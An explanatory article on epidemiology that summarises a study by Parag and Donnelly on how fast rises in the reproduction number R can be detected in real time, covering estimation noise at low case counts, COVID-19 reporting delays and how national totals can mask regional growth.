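Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, asked how quickly anyone could detect a change in R if authorities reported every infection on the day it happened. They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases. For each change, they compared the day a real-time estimate first detected it with the day an estimate that also used later data did. Rises above one took 5 to 10 times longer to detect than falls below one, and the delay was about as long as the disease's average generation interval.

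R usually rises above one after a quiet period, when there are few infections from which to estimate it. With 12,000 infections in the window, an estimated R of 1.2 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the growth is obvious. With 120 infections, the standard deviation is 0.11, and an R of 1.2 is hard to distinguish from one. More complete reporting can't help here, because too few infections occurred to estimate R precisely.

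For COVID-19, a five-day delay in detection and a delay of nine or ten days between infection and report add up to about 15 days. If R has risen to 1.3, infections will have more than doubled by then.

National totals can hide a rise for longer. If a region with a tenth of the country's infectiousness has an R of 1.5 and everywhere else has 0.9, the national R is 0.96. Local counts would show the growth sooner, though they are noisier. *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* proposes an alternative to the national R meant to detect such local growth earlier, and tests it on six COVID-19 datasets, including some from Norway, New Zealand and the UK.

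Parag and Donnelly conclude that collecting better and more varied data would help more than refining the models that process case counts. This is plausible for detecting a new wave, but the wastewater studies suggest that the gain in forecast accuracy may be modest.

Perfect data would improve case forecasts most over the first week. Two weeks ahead, most cases will come from infections that have not happened yet, and the number of those infections depends on changes in growth that no record of past infections contains.
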